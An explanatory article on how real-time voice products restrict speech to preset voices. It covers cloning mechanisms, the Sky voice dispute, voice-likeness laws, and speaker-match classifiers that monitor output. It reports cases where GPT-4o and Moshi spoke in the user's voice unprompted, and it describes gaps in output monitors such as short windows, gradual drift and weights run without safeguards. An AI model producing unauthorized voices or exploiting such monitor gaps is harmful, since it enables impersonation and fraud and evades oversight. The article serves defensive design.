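# Restricting voice generation to preset voices in real-time audio products

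## How speech models copy a voice

Real-time audio products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice, hold spoken conversations with users and answer about as quickly as a person would. Some of the speech models behind these products can imitate a person from a few seconds of their speech, but many of the products do not give users that ability. Instead, users select from a short menu of voices that the developer has chosen and prepared, and they cannot supply a sample of their own. ChatGPT offers nine preset voices. In its announcement *Introducing GPT-Live* (July 2026), OpenAI says the model that now runs ChatGPT Voice has "safeguards to prevent it from imitating a real person's voice."

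The restriction limits voice cloning, which means generating new speech that sounds like a particular person from a sample of that person's voice. The earliest systems stitched together recorded fragments of one speaker, so every new voice needed its own database, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026). Neural networks then cut the amount of audio needed, but engineers still had to fine-tune the model (continue its training) on each new speaker and store a separate copy. From about 2018, researchers began to supply information about the speaker at the moment of use, without changing the trained network. By 2023, a system called VALL-E could use a few seconds of audio to copy a speaker who was not in its training data. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning.

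Voice Engine, a text-to-speech model that OpenAI first developed in late 2022, belongs to this last group. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) briefly explains in plain language how the model turns written text into audio.

OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings of people talking, paired with transcripts, and the model learned to predict the most probable sounds a speaker would make for a given transcript. A retired teacher from Glasgow and a teenager from Texas will read the same sentence very differently, so no model can predict recordings well from the words alone. The model also has to learn how accents, voices and speaking styles vary between people. After training, Voice Engine can produce a sentence as different kinds of speaker would say it.

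To generate speech, the model needs text and a 15-second sample of the target speaker. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the audio closely matches how the speaker would say the text. Many image generators use the same general technique, called diffusion. OpenAI does not fine-tune the model for each speaker, so switching voices only requires a different sample.

The model draws its audio *a* from a probability distribution P(*a* | *t*, *s*), where *t* is the text and *s* is the voice sample. Replacing *s* with a sample of another person's voice makes the same network generate speech from the same text in that voice.

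A sample used as *s* is a voice prompt, a short piece of audio that sets the voice in which a speech model speaks. A speaker embedding, which is a list of numbers representing how a speaker sounds, can carry the same information. A separate network computes the list from audio, typically a network trained to tell whether two recordings come from the same person. Two recordings of one speaker should yield similar lists even if the words are completely different.

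Embeddings capture rhythm and emotion weakly, according to Sun and colleagues, whereas a voice prompt carries nearly everything in the recording, sometimes including the background noise. *MM-Sonate* (2026), a paper on generating video and sound together, describes the speaker's features in a bare audio prompt as "deeply entangled", so a developer who wants the timbre without the mood can't easily separate them. The paper also covers systems that combine a prompt with an embedding, and others that take written instructions about how the voice should vary.

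Researchers also use embeddings to score how closely a piece of generated speech matches a given speaker. They treat the embeddings of the speech and the speaker, *u* and *v*, as arrows in a space of many dimensions and compute the cosine of the angle between them, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|). This number, called the cosine similarity, is 1 if the arrows point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated.

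The obvious danger is impersonation. Fraudsters have used a cloned voice to pass as a chief executive, and in 2024 American voters received robocalls in a copy of President Biden's voice. Listeners often can't detect a clone. In a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues summarize, people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

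### Three designs for a product that talks

Voice Engine only reads text aloud. A conversational product also has to process the user's speech. Developers have built such products in three ways, and the choice among them matters a good deal for voice cloning.

The oldest design, the cascade, chains three models. One transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and *DuplexCascade* (2026), a paper proposing a faster version, describes the cascade as still the design of most deployed systems. Each handoff takes time and loses information, such as the user's tone. This loss helps developers control which voices are produced, because the transcript leaves out the user's voice. The text-to-speech model receives only the text and the voice the developer has chosen, so it can't copy the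 user's voice unless somebody deliberately sends it a sample.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024, replaced the chain with a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document that accompanied the model, gives its average response time to audio as 320 milliseconds, similar to a person's in conversation. Advanced Voice Mode, the product OpenAI built on the model, still worked in turns. It waited for silence before replying, so it could reply too early when a user paused to think.

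GPT-Live is a full-duplex model, which means it listens and speaks at the same time instead of taking turns. Many times a second, it decides whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It hands harder questions to a separate text model and keeps chatting in the meantime. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) describes it to developers as "a single model that reasons over incoming and outgoing audio together".

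### The user's voice inside the model

A language model works on tokens, small units drawn from a fixed list, so a developer who wants it to handle speech usually has to convert the sound into tokens first. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how that conversion has changed. An early kind of token preserved what a person said but not who was saying it, which was enough for a model that only had to understand speech. A model that also has to speak naturally needs tokens that preserve the sound, and these also preserve the speaker's voice.

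Moshi, a full-duplex model that the Paris laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, has an audio encoder that cuts speech into 12.5 frames a second and describes each frame with eight tokens. The first token carries mostly meaning, and the other seven carry acoustic detail. Ten seconds of a user talking therefore adds 1,000 tokens to the model's context, the material it can draw on when it produces its next output. Most of those tokens describe how the user sounds. Some newer systems skip tokens and feed the model continuous measurements of the audio, which retain still more acoustic detail.

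When a speech-to-speech model takes a user's speech as input, it also gets a sample of the user's voice, even if nobody uploads a recording or asks for a clone.

GPT-4o gets its approved voice in a similar way. OpenAI puts a voice sample in the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, and the user's speech follows. The context then contains at least two voices, and the model must have learned which one to speak in. It usually uses the right one, but OpenAI found a few cases during testing in which GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI classifies this as unauthorized voice generation, its term for speech in any voice other than the approved one, whether or not the user was trying to get it.

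In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) at Kyutai tested the Moshi model for the same fault. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker, computed a speaker embedding for each segment of Moshi's speech, and checked whether it was closer to Moshi's own opening segment or to the other speaker's. It was closer to Moshi's in 10,249 cases and to the other speaker's in 133, or 1.3%. Some of those 133 may not have been imitations, because a muffled or odd-sounding segment could be closer to the other voice without resembling it much. The researchers also found no sign of voice drift, an unrequested change in the model's voice as a session goes on, over the roughly 45 seconds they tracked. They attribute this consistency to the last stage of training, in which Moshi's side of the conversation always had the same voice.

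### Preset and cloned voices from one mechanism

A preset voice can be a cloned voice. In November 2023, OpenAI released a text-to-speech service for developers with six preset voices. The service ran on Voice Engine, a voice cloning model, and each of the six voices came from a 15-second sample that OpenAI had made with professional voice actors. A website that used one of them to read its blog posts aloud was using a copy of the voice of an actor who had agreed to the work.

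In the notation from earlier, OpenAI had recorded six values of *s*, the voice sample, and let developers pick among them. A cloning service could use the same network and differ only in letting the customer supply *s*.

The same holds for full-duplex models. Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA took Moshi, which spoke in one fixed voice, and trained it further to accept a voice prompt. Moshi handles three streams at once: the user's audio, the model's own audio and the text of what the model is saying. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaPlex*, place a short speech sample on the model's own audio stream before the conversation begins, as if the model had already been talking in that voice, and it carries on in the same voice afterwards. The cosine similarity between the sample and the model's later speech averaged 0.57, against 0.10 for the original Moshi. (Google's Gemini scored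 0.00 on the same test, which is no mark against its quality. It was speaking in its own fixed voice and had no reason to resemble the sample.)

In PersonaPlex, a preset voice is a voice prompt loaded beforehand. The voice prompt comes first in the setup, before the written instructions, so that an operator who doesn't need cloning can process it in advance and save time at the start of each call.

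Some commercial services let developers select preset and custom voices in the same way. In OpenAI's current developer guide, GPT-Live has a single voice setting that accepts either the name of a preset voice, such as "marin", or the ID of a custom voice, which is made for one customer from a recording or a written description. OpenAI warns customers who supply a recording that the model copies "tone, cadence, energy, pauses, habits", so they should record exactly the voice they want. xAI, which develops the Grok models, says in its *Custom Voices* documentation that cloned voices are "interchangeable with built-in voices across all voice APIs" (an API is an interface through which other software uses a model). According to Microsoft's *Get a speaker profile ID for the personal voice*, customers of its personal voice feature submit a spoken consent statement and a clean sample of 5 to 90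 seconds. The service then encodes the speaker's characteristics in an ID that software can use for text-to-speech.

A preset voice can come from training instead of a sample loaded at the start of a conversation. Moshi's fixed voice, for example, came from training on one consistent voice. But if a model does speak from a sample, removing the upload button from the product doesn't remove the model's ability to clone voices.

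### Where a restriction can sit

Developers can put the restriction inside the model or around it. Model-level safeguards are trained into the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on sample replies in the approved voices. System-level safeguards are added around the model and include restricted interfaces, checks on the output and monitoring of use. One example is the separate program that compares GPT-4o's speech with the selected preset voice and cuts the speech off if they don't match.

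Users of the finished product encounter the model's training and the system-level protections together, so they can't easily tell which is preventing misuse, but testers can. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the company had people attack the model without the system-level protections to see how well the training held up by itself. Impersonation was among the things they tried.

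This protection varies by deployment channel, meaning whether people use a model through a consumer app, a developer interface or downloadable weights. In ChatGPT, GPT-Live-1 speaks only in the preset voices. Through the API, which opened in September 2026, eligible business customers can have it speak in a voice made from a recording if the speaker has recorded a statement of consent. NVIDIA has published the weights of PersonaPlex, and whoever downloads them chooses the voice prompt.

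## Choosing which voices a product will offer

Whoever supplies the voice prompt decides who the model will sound like, so a developer first has to decide how much control over the prompt to give customers. Existing products range from giving customers no control to giving them full control.

### From one fixed voice to open cloning

The narrowest option is a single fixed voice, as in Kyutai's Moshi. The developer needs only one speaker and one agreement, and any other voice in the output is clearly an error. However, users can't choose a voice, and all products built on the model sound alike.

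A menu of preset voices, like ChatGPT's, gives users some choice while the developer still knows every speaker. Staff can meet each actor, agree on terms and listen to the finished voice before release. But each new voice requires hiring another actor, so menus stay short and can't cover many accents, ages or languages.

Some services generate voices from a written description, so a game studio might ask for an elderly Scotsman with a bad temper. The model takes no recording, so the customer can't give it a particular person's voice to copy. But the developer may no longer hear each voice before it is used, and a customer can write a description with a famous person in mind.

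A less restrictive option is to accept recordings from customers if the speaker has consented, as Microsoft does with its personal voice feature. This serves customers who need a particular voice, such as a company with a spokesperson under contract or a patient who is losing the ability to speak. But a recording doesn't show who uploaded it, and a fraudster can have a good sample of someone else's voice, so the developer has to verify consent as well as ask for it.

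Open cloning removes that check, so anyone can use any recording, as is the case for people who run NVIDIA's PersonaPlex on their own computers. People with harmless purposes (probably most users) avoid the paperwork and don't have to send a company a sample of their voice, but fraudsters avoid the paperwork too.

The largest step on this scale comes when a product starts to accept recordings, because the developer no longer chooses the voices and can only vet those that customers bring. By the end of 2023, OpenAI was using Voice Engine both for preset voices and for voices generated from recordings.

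### OpenAI's choices from 2022 to 2024

OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model, in late 2022, before it had a product that talked. It tested the model internally on a mix of public and private voice samples. OpenAI says it used the resulting audio only for testing, not to train its products' models. In the summer of 2023, the company demonstrated Voice Engine to senior policymakers around the world and discussed the risks with them.

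The public releases that followed offered only preset voices. In September 2023, OpenAI used Voice Engine to give ChatGPT five preset voices, and it confined the model to that use because of the risks. In November, it released the text-to-speech service with six preset voices. Outside developers could use these voices in their own products, but they couldn't add their own. Late that year, OpenAI began private tests in which a few partners could make new voices from samples.

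OpenAI described these tests in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* on March 29, 2024. About ten developers were taking part, according to PhoneArena's *AI voice cloning*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. OpenAI had scaled back its rollout plans after hearing from policymakers and educators.

The partners' projects suggest some limits of a preset menu. Age of Learning, an education company, wanted a wider range of speakers for children's reading material than the presets could represent. HeyGen translated customers' videos into other languages while keeping the original speaker's voice and accent, so a French speaker's sample produced English with a French accent. Dimagi, which makes tools for community health workers, used the model to give spoken feedback in Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Other partners worked with people who could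 not speak or had lost their speech.

OpenAI required partners to obtain explicit and informed consent from the original speaker and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. Partners could not impersonate a person or an organization without consent or a legal right to do so. They also could not build features that let individual users create their own voices, so only the partners could supply a voice sample. OpenAI watermarked the audio to help trace where a recording came from, and monitored how partners used the model.

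Most of these terms are promises, and OpenAI would have to rely on monitoring to learn that a partner had broken one. This is reasonable with ten partners, because the company can know each of them and cut off any one. The terms would protect much less well with a hundred thousand customers, and OpenAI named two further safeguards that any broad release should have.

Speaker verification confirms that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice to the service. What OpenAI calls a "no-go voice list" would detect and block new voices that are too similar to those of prominent figures. No list could include everyone's voice, so a schoolteacher whose former pupil wants to clone her voice has to depend on verification. For prominent people such as politicians, the list adds some protection if an impostor gets past verification.

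OpenAI did not explain how it would build the list, but one simple way would be to use speaker embeddings. The service would compute an embedding *u* from the submitted sample and compare it with a stored embedding *v*ᵢ for each prominent person *i*. It would refuse the sample if the cosine similarity between *u* and any *v*ᵢ exceeded some threshold *τ*. Choosing *τ* is difficult because a threshold that is too high lets good imitations pass, while one that is too low rejects people whose own voices resemble a celebrity's.

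OpenAI chose to "preview but not widely release" voice cloning for the time being. In the announcement, it also urged other institutions to prepare, for example by phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts.

In June 2024, OpenAI extended the policy to GPT-4o, saying the model would speak only in preset voices from professional actors at general release. The company presented this as consistent with its caution over Voice Engine. The promise was harder to keep with GPT-4o, because the model hears the user's voice and could imitate it even if OpenAI refuses uploaded recordings.

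By then OpenAI had learned that preset voices can also cause problems. Three weeks earlier, it had withdrawn one of ChatGPT's five original voices because a film star said it sounded like her.

### How OpenAI cast its presets

OpenAI describes its search for those five voices, which took about five months, in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). In early 2023, the company set criteria with independent casting directors and producers. They wanted actors who came from diverse backgrounds or spoke several languages, and voices that were approachable, easy to listen to, warm and "timeless".

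The call for talent went out on May 10, 2023, and drew more than 400 submissions from voice and screen actors in under a week. The flier was for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 years old, according to a Washington Post description that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes in *'Sky' Speaks!*. Applicants recorded a script of ChatGPT replies, including answers about mindfulness, ideas for a trip and small talk about the user's day.

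The casting team picked 14 actors, narrowed the list and presented its favorites to OpenAI, where an internal team chose the five who would voice Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. The actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July, and OpenAI added their voices to ChatGPT on September 25.

Unlike actors in ordinary voice-over jobs, the actor behind a preset voice can't know the script in advance or approve each sentence, because the product will generate new speech in millions of private conversations. OpenAI says it discussed the technology's capabilities, limits and risks with each actor before they committed to the project. It describes their pay as above top-of-market rates, and the pay continues for as long as its products use their voices. It does not name the actors, citing their privacy. They have since recorded more material for GPT-4o.

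This process deals with consent thoroughly, since each speaker auditioned for the job, heard about the risks and gets paid. It gives less assurance that a voice won't resemble a famous person's. The criteria describe the sort of warm, charismatic voice that film producers also look for, so a successful search was always likely to find someone who sounded a bit like a film star.

### The dispute over Sky

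On September 11, 2023, two weeks before the voices went live, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with the actress Scarlett Johansson about becoming a sixth voice for ChatGPT. She declined through her agent a week later. On May 10, 2024, Altman contacted her team again to ask if she might reconsider.

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o three days later, using Sky. That day Altman posted the single word "her" on X, the title of a 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI system voiced by Johansson. Altman had earlier called it his favorite film about AI, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024).

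In a statement carried by Fortune (2024), Johansson said she had turned down Altman's offer for personal reasons. She said he had told her that her voice would be "comforting to people" who felt uneasy about the technology. The demonstration left her "shocked, angered and in disbelief", and she said her closest friends could not tell Sky's voice from hers. Her lawyers wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI had made the voice, and OpenAI then, in her words, "reluctantly" took it down.

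OpenAI says that Sky's voice belongs to a different professional actress, speaking naturally, and that it paused Sky on May 19 out of respect for Johansson. Altman said OpenAI had cast this actress before anyone approached Johansson, and he apologized for not communicating better. The published dates support this order, since the actors finished recording in July 2023 and he first spoke with Johansson in September.

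That order of events doesn't rule out that someone at OpenAI had Johansson in mind from the start. The best evidence on this point is The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, which draws on documents, recordings, casting directors and the agent of the actress who played Sky. The agent said the actress had confirmed that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The Post also listened to brief recordings of the actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

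The agent has an interest in the matter and spoke anonymously, but the recordings are hard to dismiss. If the actress already sounded like Sky at her audition, OpenAI didn't need to alter her voice to create Sky. But the recordings can't show why the selectors liked her. NPR noted that nobody outside the company knew whether Altman had ever privately suggested Johansson as an inspiration. OpenAI says he was not following the casting closely and left it to Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. She told NPR she hadn't known what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing her voice to Sky's.

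NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to measure how similar Sky's voice was to Johansson's. Researchers there used several AI models to compare audio of Sky from the GPT-4o demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than 98% of the other actresses' voices were, but the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as even more similar.

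The researchers also found that Sky's pitch was slightly higher than Johansson's and that Johansson's voice was slightly breathier. Sky was more expressive than Johansson is in *Her*, and far more expressive than she is in ordinary speech. The estimated length of the vocal tract, the passage from the throat to the lips and nose, was identical for both. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

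Other comparisons had similar results. Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning, plotted speaker embeddings for several voices and found Sky's voice close to Johansson's but distinguishable from it. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reported another analysis that found no match.

The Arizona figures give some support to both sides. Johansson's rank in the top 2% of 600 actresses is a strong resemblance, and it suggests that the likeness her friends heard was real. But it also means that about a dozen actresses were at least as close to Sky as she was, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI copied all of them. A similarity score can show that two voices are alike, but not that one is a copy of the other, let alone what the casting team intended.

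Sky had been in ChatGPT for more than seven months before the demonstration, so the performance may have mattered as much as the voice. An actor's sample sets how a preset sounds, but the model controls the delivery of each line, and GPT-4o could laugh, tease and change its tone in ways the older product could not. A listener who had seen *Her*, and perhaps read Altman's post, had good reason to think of Johansson.

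OpenAI's two proposed safeguards would probably have given different results for Sky. The voice would have passed speaker verification, because the woman who recorded it had agreed to the job. A no-go list might have rejected it. If the list had included all 600 actresses, with a threshold strict enough to flag Sky's similarity to Johansson, Sky would have matched about a dozen of them, based on the Arizona rankings. OpenAI would then have had to tell a working actress that she couldn't license her natural voice because more famous women sound like her, which seems unfair. But if developers could use any soundalike who signs a contract, a company that a celebrity has turned down could hire the nearest match.

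OpenAI said that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice". This principle depends on intent, which outsiders can rarely check. To be believed later, a developer needs casting records, audition tapes and a pre-launch comparison with well-known voices. OpenAI had casting records and audition tapes, which did much to support its account, but it still had to stop offering the disputed voice.

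### Laws on voices and on the tools that copy them

Tennessee has gone further than most states in protecting voices by law. It enacted the *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, or ELVIS Act, in March 2024, the same month OpenAI previewed Voice Engine. The act took effect that July, about six weeks after OpenAI paused its Sky voice.

The act gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their voice. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. An older Tennessee law mainly covered advertising, merchandise and fundraising. People can now also sue anyone who makes their voice available to the public knowing that the use is unauthorized. Right of Publicity Roadmap, an online guide to these laws, notes that such claims no longer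 require a commercial context and seem to be limited only by the First Amendment.

A contract with the actor who records a preset voice may not be enough to protect the developer. If the public readily identifies the voice as someone else's, that person has at least an arguable claim. The developer could answer that the voice is the actor's own, not a simulation, and that it didn't know of any unauthorized use. The wording of the act doesn't settle which side would win.

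A separate provision makes a person liable for distributing software or another technology if its "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's voice and the person knows that the individual has not authorized this. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that it remained to be seen how courts would interpret the phrase.

The provision seems unlikely to apply to a product with preset voices like ChatGPT, whose primary function is conversation. It would clearly apply to an app that only spoke as one named singer without permission. An open cloning service falls between these cases. Its owner could argue that the service isn't aimed at any particular individual, because customers choose whose voice to clone. A plaintiff could reply that every use of the service produces a particular individual's voice, and that it has no other function.

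A bill in Congress would settle that question in the owner's favor. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as the Judiciary Committee reported it on June 24, 2026, would create a national right to authorize digital replicas of one's voice or visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, highly realistic computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. Anyone who knowingly made one available to the public without authorization would be liable, with exceptions for news, documentary, satire and some other uses.

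Under the bill, the maker of a tool would be liable if it designed the tool primarily to produce unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", if the tool has only limited commercial use apart from producing such replicas, or if the maker markets it for that purpose. Under a safe harbor, making any other tool available would not by itself make a company liable for the replicas that people create with it.

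A general cloning service marketed for audiobooks and translation would probably be safe under the U.S. Senate bill, even if some customers misused it. The bill would therefore not push developers toward presets. OpenAI's restriction on GPT-4o was stricter than anything the bill would require.

Presets might even expose a developer to a kind of claim that open cloning avoids. If a preset sounds like a film star, the developer chose that voice and sends the audio to the public from its own servers, whereas a customer who uploads a stolen recording to a cloning tool chooses whose voice to copy. The developer could still invoke the safe harbor, and a court would have to decide whether a provision about tools covers a voice that the toolmaker selected.

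In such a case over Sky, Johansson's statement that her friends couldn't tell the difference would help her show that the voice was readily identifiable as hers. The Arizona rankings would help OpenAI, because they often placed Hathaway and Russell ahead of her. Johansson would also have to prove that OpenAI knew the voice was an unauthorized replica or had willfully avoided finding out. The bill protects companies outside its category of online services if they remove the material as soon as feasible after they gain that knowledge. A developer in doubt would therefore have good reason to withdraw the voice quickly, as OpenAI did, even if it disagreed with the complaint.

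The bill would also change the contracts behind presets. A living adult could license a digital replica for no more than ten years at a time, in a signed written agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. OpenAI pays its actors for as long as it uses their voices, and an arrangement like that would need renewing under the bill. A developer that wanted to move an actor's voice from a text-to-speech service to a conversational model would need a description that covered both. Licenses governed by a collective bargaining agreement on digital replicas are exempt from these limits, but the limits would still apply to a company that hires nonunion actors outside such an agreement.

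The NO FAKES Act is not law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026). On September 30, Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to pass it in the full Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, blocked it.

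Cruz worried that the bill could cover satire, or AI-generated images like those that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill exempts satire and parody, but only when the use is "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest, and people could dispute both conditions in court. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who sponsors the bill with Blackburn, replied that it had been through hearings, technical review and committee votes, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

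Tennessee's ELVIS Act may well survive even if the NO FAKES Act passes, because it is already in force and the sponsors' summary of the bill lists the preemption of "future state laws" on digital replicas (*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office). A developer that offers open cloning nationwide could then have a federal safe harbor and still be liable in Tennessee, depending on how a court there reads "primary purpose or function".

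## Keeping the output in the chosen voice

Once a developer has chosen its preset voices, it has to make the model speak only in those voices. This is harder with a speech-to-speech model than with a text-to-speech service, because the user's voice is also part of the input.

For GPT-4o's release in ChatGPT, OpenAI combined four safeguards: an approved voice sample in the system message, training on answers in that voice, an interface that accepts only listed voices, and a separate program that checks the speech as the model produces it.

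### GPT-4o's four layers

The voice sample in the system message sets the voice the model should use. Without a sample, GPT-4o could plausibly answer in any of many voices, and might use a different one in each conversation. The sample makes one voice far more likely than the rest. Because it comes before anything the user says, the model has an approved voice available from its first word.

But a model trained only to predict what comes next in recordings treats the sample like any other audio. Either person in a conversation may speak next, so one plausible continuation is the user's next sentence in the user's own voice.

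Developers can teach a model to keep to the chosen voice during post-training, the stage after initial training in which the model learns from examples of how they want it to behave. The ideal answers in all of GPT-4o's post-training audio used the voice from the system message, so the model learned to speak in that voice rather than the user's.

Kyutai relied on training alone to keep Moshi in its fixed voice, and 1.3% of Moshi's segments were still closer to the other speaker's voice than to its own. Training is also less dependable when a conversation doesn't resemble the training examples. OpenAI linked some of GPT-4o's unrequested imitations to short, often inaudible messages from users who were coughing or in a noisy place, such as a car. Spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and more of those turns are incomplete or garbled.

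The interface accepts the name of a voice instead of a recording because training a model to follow the sample doesn't limit whose voice the sample contains. In the forum thread *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents*, a developer reports requesting a voice called "sdsdf" from Microsoft's Azure service, which also hosts OpenAI's models. The service rejected the request and listed the eight names it would accept.

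OpenAI's current reference for its Realtime API, the developer interface for live speech, lists ten built-in voices as well as custom ones. Developers can't change the voice during a session once the model has spoken.

An interface can limit which voices people select, but the model may still speak in a different one. In another forum post, *Voice setting not applied consistently despite correct session.update sequence*, a developer reported that some replies came in a male voice, probably "echo", even though the API had confirmed the voice "marin" at every step. If that guess is right, the mistake was harmless because "echo" is also an approved voice. The interface also can't stop a user from playing a recording of someone into the microphone and asking the model to imitate it.

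The last layer, the output voice classifier, checks speech as the model generates it. If the classifier blocks a mismatched voice, the conversation ends. Unlike the other layers, it can catch a wrong voice even if no one anticipated the cause, which might be an attack, a cough or a software bug.

The training is the only safeguard built into the model. OpenAI can change the sample, the interface or the classifier without retraining GPT-4o, but someone who obtained the model's weights could run it without any of them.

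### How a program compares two voices

OpenAI has not published the design of its classifier. A footnote in the system card calls it a "speaker match classifier", which suggests some form of speaker verification, the standard technique for testing whether two recordings come from the same person.

A system could verify that output stays in a preset voice by comparing speaker embeddings of the most recent output and a reference recording of the preset. It would block the speech if their cosine similarity fell below a threshold *τ*, whereas a no-go list would block speech that was too similar to a listed voice. Researchers commonly score voices by cosine similarity, as in *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness* (2026).

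The system can let a wrong voice through (a miss) or block the right one (a false alarm). Raising the threshold *τ* reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Researchers often summarize a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally likely.

No single threshold *τ* works for every network, because different networks spread their scores differently. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025), a tool for generating spoken dialogues, flags a possible change of voice if the similarity between a character's consecutive lines falls below 0.9. NVIDIA's PersonaPlex cloned voices successfully with an average similarity of only 0.57. A developer has to set *τ* by testing its own voices with its own network.

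Kyutai avoided the problem in its test of Moshi by checking only which of two speakers each segment resembled more. That works for measuring how often a model copies the user, but a product that relied on it could let a third person's voice through if that voice were even slightly closer to the preset than to the user's.

Voices other than the chosen one can come from the training data. *Moshi* reports that a version of Kyutai's model trained on the raw data reproduced one much-repeated 16-second clip in up to 0.19% of its unprompted outputs. Removing duplicates from the data stopped the repetition. The researchers also found no repetition in the version fine-tuned for conversation, but warned that someone could override fine-tuning.

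Comparing each segment with a fixed reference would reveal a gradual change in voice that comparing it only with the previous segment would miss. Suppose each segment's embedding points 10 degrees away from the last, always in the same direction. The similarity between neighboring segments is cos 10°, or about 0.98, which looks safe. But after nine steps, the embedding is 90 degrees from where it began, and its similarity to the original is 0.

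Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech*, tested detectors that compare neighboring segments. They made 128 clips of 9 to 40 seconds. Half kept one speaker throughout, sometimes with added noise or a slight change in speed. The other half switched speakers abruptly or blended one into another.

The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real changes that the detector catches). A fixed threshold of 0.9 scored at most 61.7%. That is poor, since flagging every clip would score about 67% on the usual version of the measure. Language models that received the similarity scores as text scored up to 90.7%, but running one every few seconds to monitor a phone call would be expensive.

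### Accuracy against speed

Designers of a classifier that runs during a conversation have to choose how much speech it collects before it acts. A longer window provides more evidence, but the user may hear more of the wrong voice in the meantime.

Very short windows are much less accurate. In *Recursive Attentive Pooling for Extracting Speaker Embeddings from Multi-Speaker Recordings* (2024), researchers cut both recordings in each test pair to the same length. The equal error rate was 16.4% at one second, 5.2% at two, 2.7% at three, 1.4% at five and 1.2% at ten. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), a standard system's equal error rate rose from 2.4% at three seconds to 18.4% at one.

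A product with preset voices has an easier task than these tests, because the developer can record as much reference audio as it likes and only the output has to be short. *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement at Samsung Research, with a five-second reference and one second of new speech. Three standard systems had equal error rates of 3.9% to 4.8%, compared with about 1% on full recordings. Training on shorter clips with the paper's method lowered the rates to between 3.3% and 3.7%.

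People say two or three words in one second and perhaps a dozen in five. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to read a long message, stopping it after five seconds prevents most of the harm. But a user who suddenly hears their own voice from the phone will probably be alarmed after one second. GPT-4o's best-known failure in testing began with the word "No!", so any window of several seconds would have included other speech or come too late.

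Longer windows help because they make the scores less erratic. Huang and colleagues give a formula for this. Let *μ*₀ be the average similarity between segments in the same voice and *μ*′ the average between different voices, with the threshold *τ* somewhere between them. Let *Δ* be the distance from *τ* to the nearer average, and *σ* the typical scatter of the scores. The probability of a wrong decision about a clip of three segments is then at most

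4 exp(−*Δ*² / 2*σ*²).

If the averages were, to use made-up numbers, 0.7 and 0.2, with *τ* halfway between them at 0.45, *Δ* would be 0.25. With a scatter *σ* of 0.1, the formula allows an error rate of up to 18%. Halving *σ* to 0.05 lowers that limit to about 0.0015%. But the formula holds only if extreme scores are as rare as they are in a bell curve, which the paper's stated assumption of limited variance doesn't guarantee. A laugh, a whisper or a burst of noise could easily make extreme scores more common than a bell curve predicts.

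The number of decisions matters as well as the accuracy of each one. If the model speaks for five minutes in a conversation and the classifier judges each three-second stretch separately, the classifier makes 100 decisions. With a false-alarm rate of 2.7% per decision and independent errors, it would wrongly interrupt 93% of ordinary conversations. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.01% per decision.

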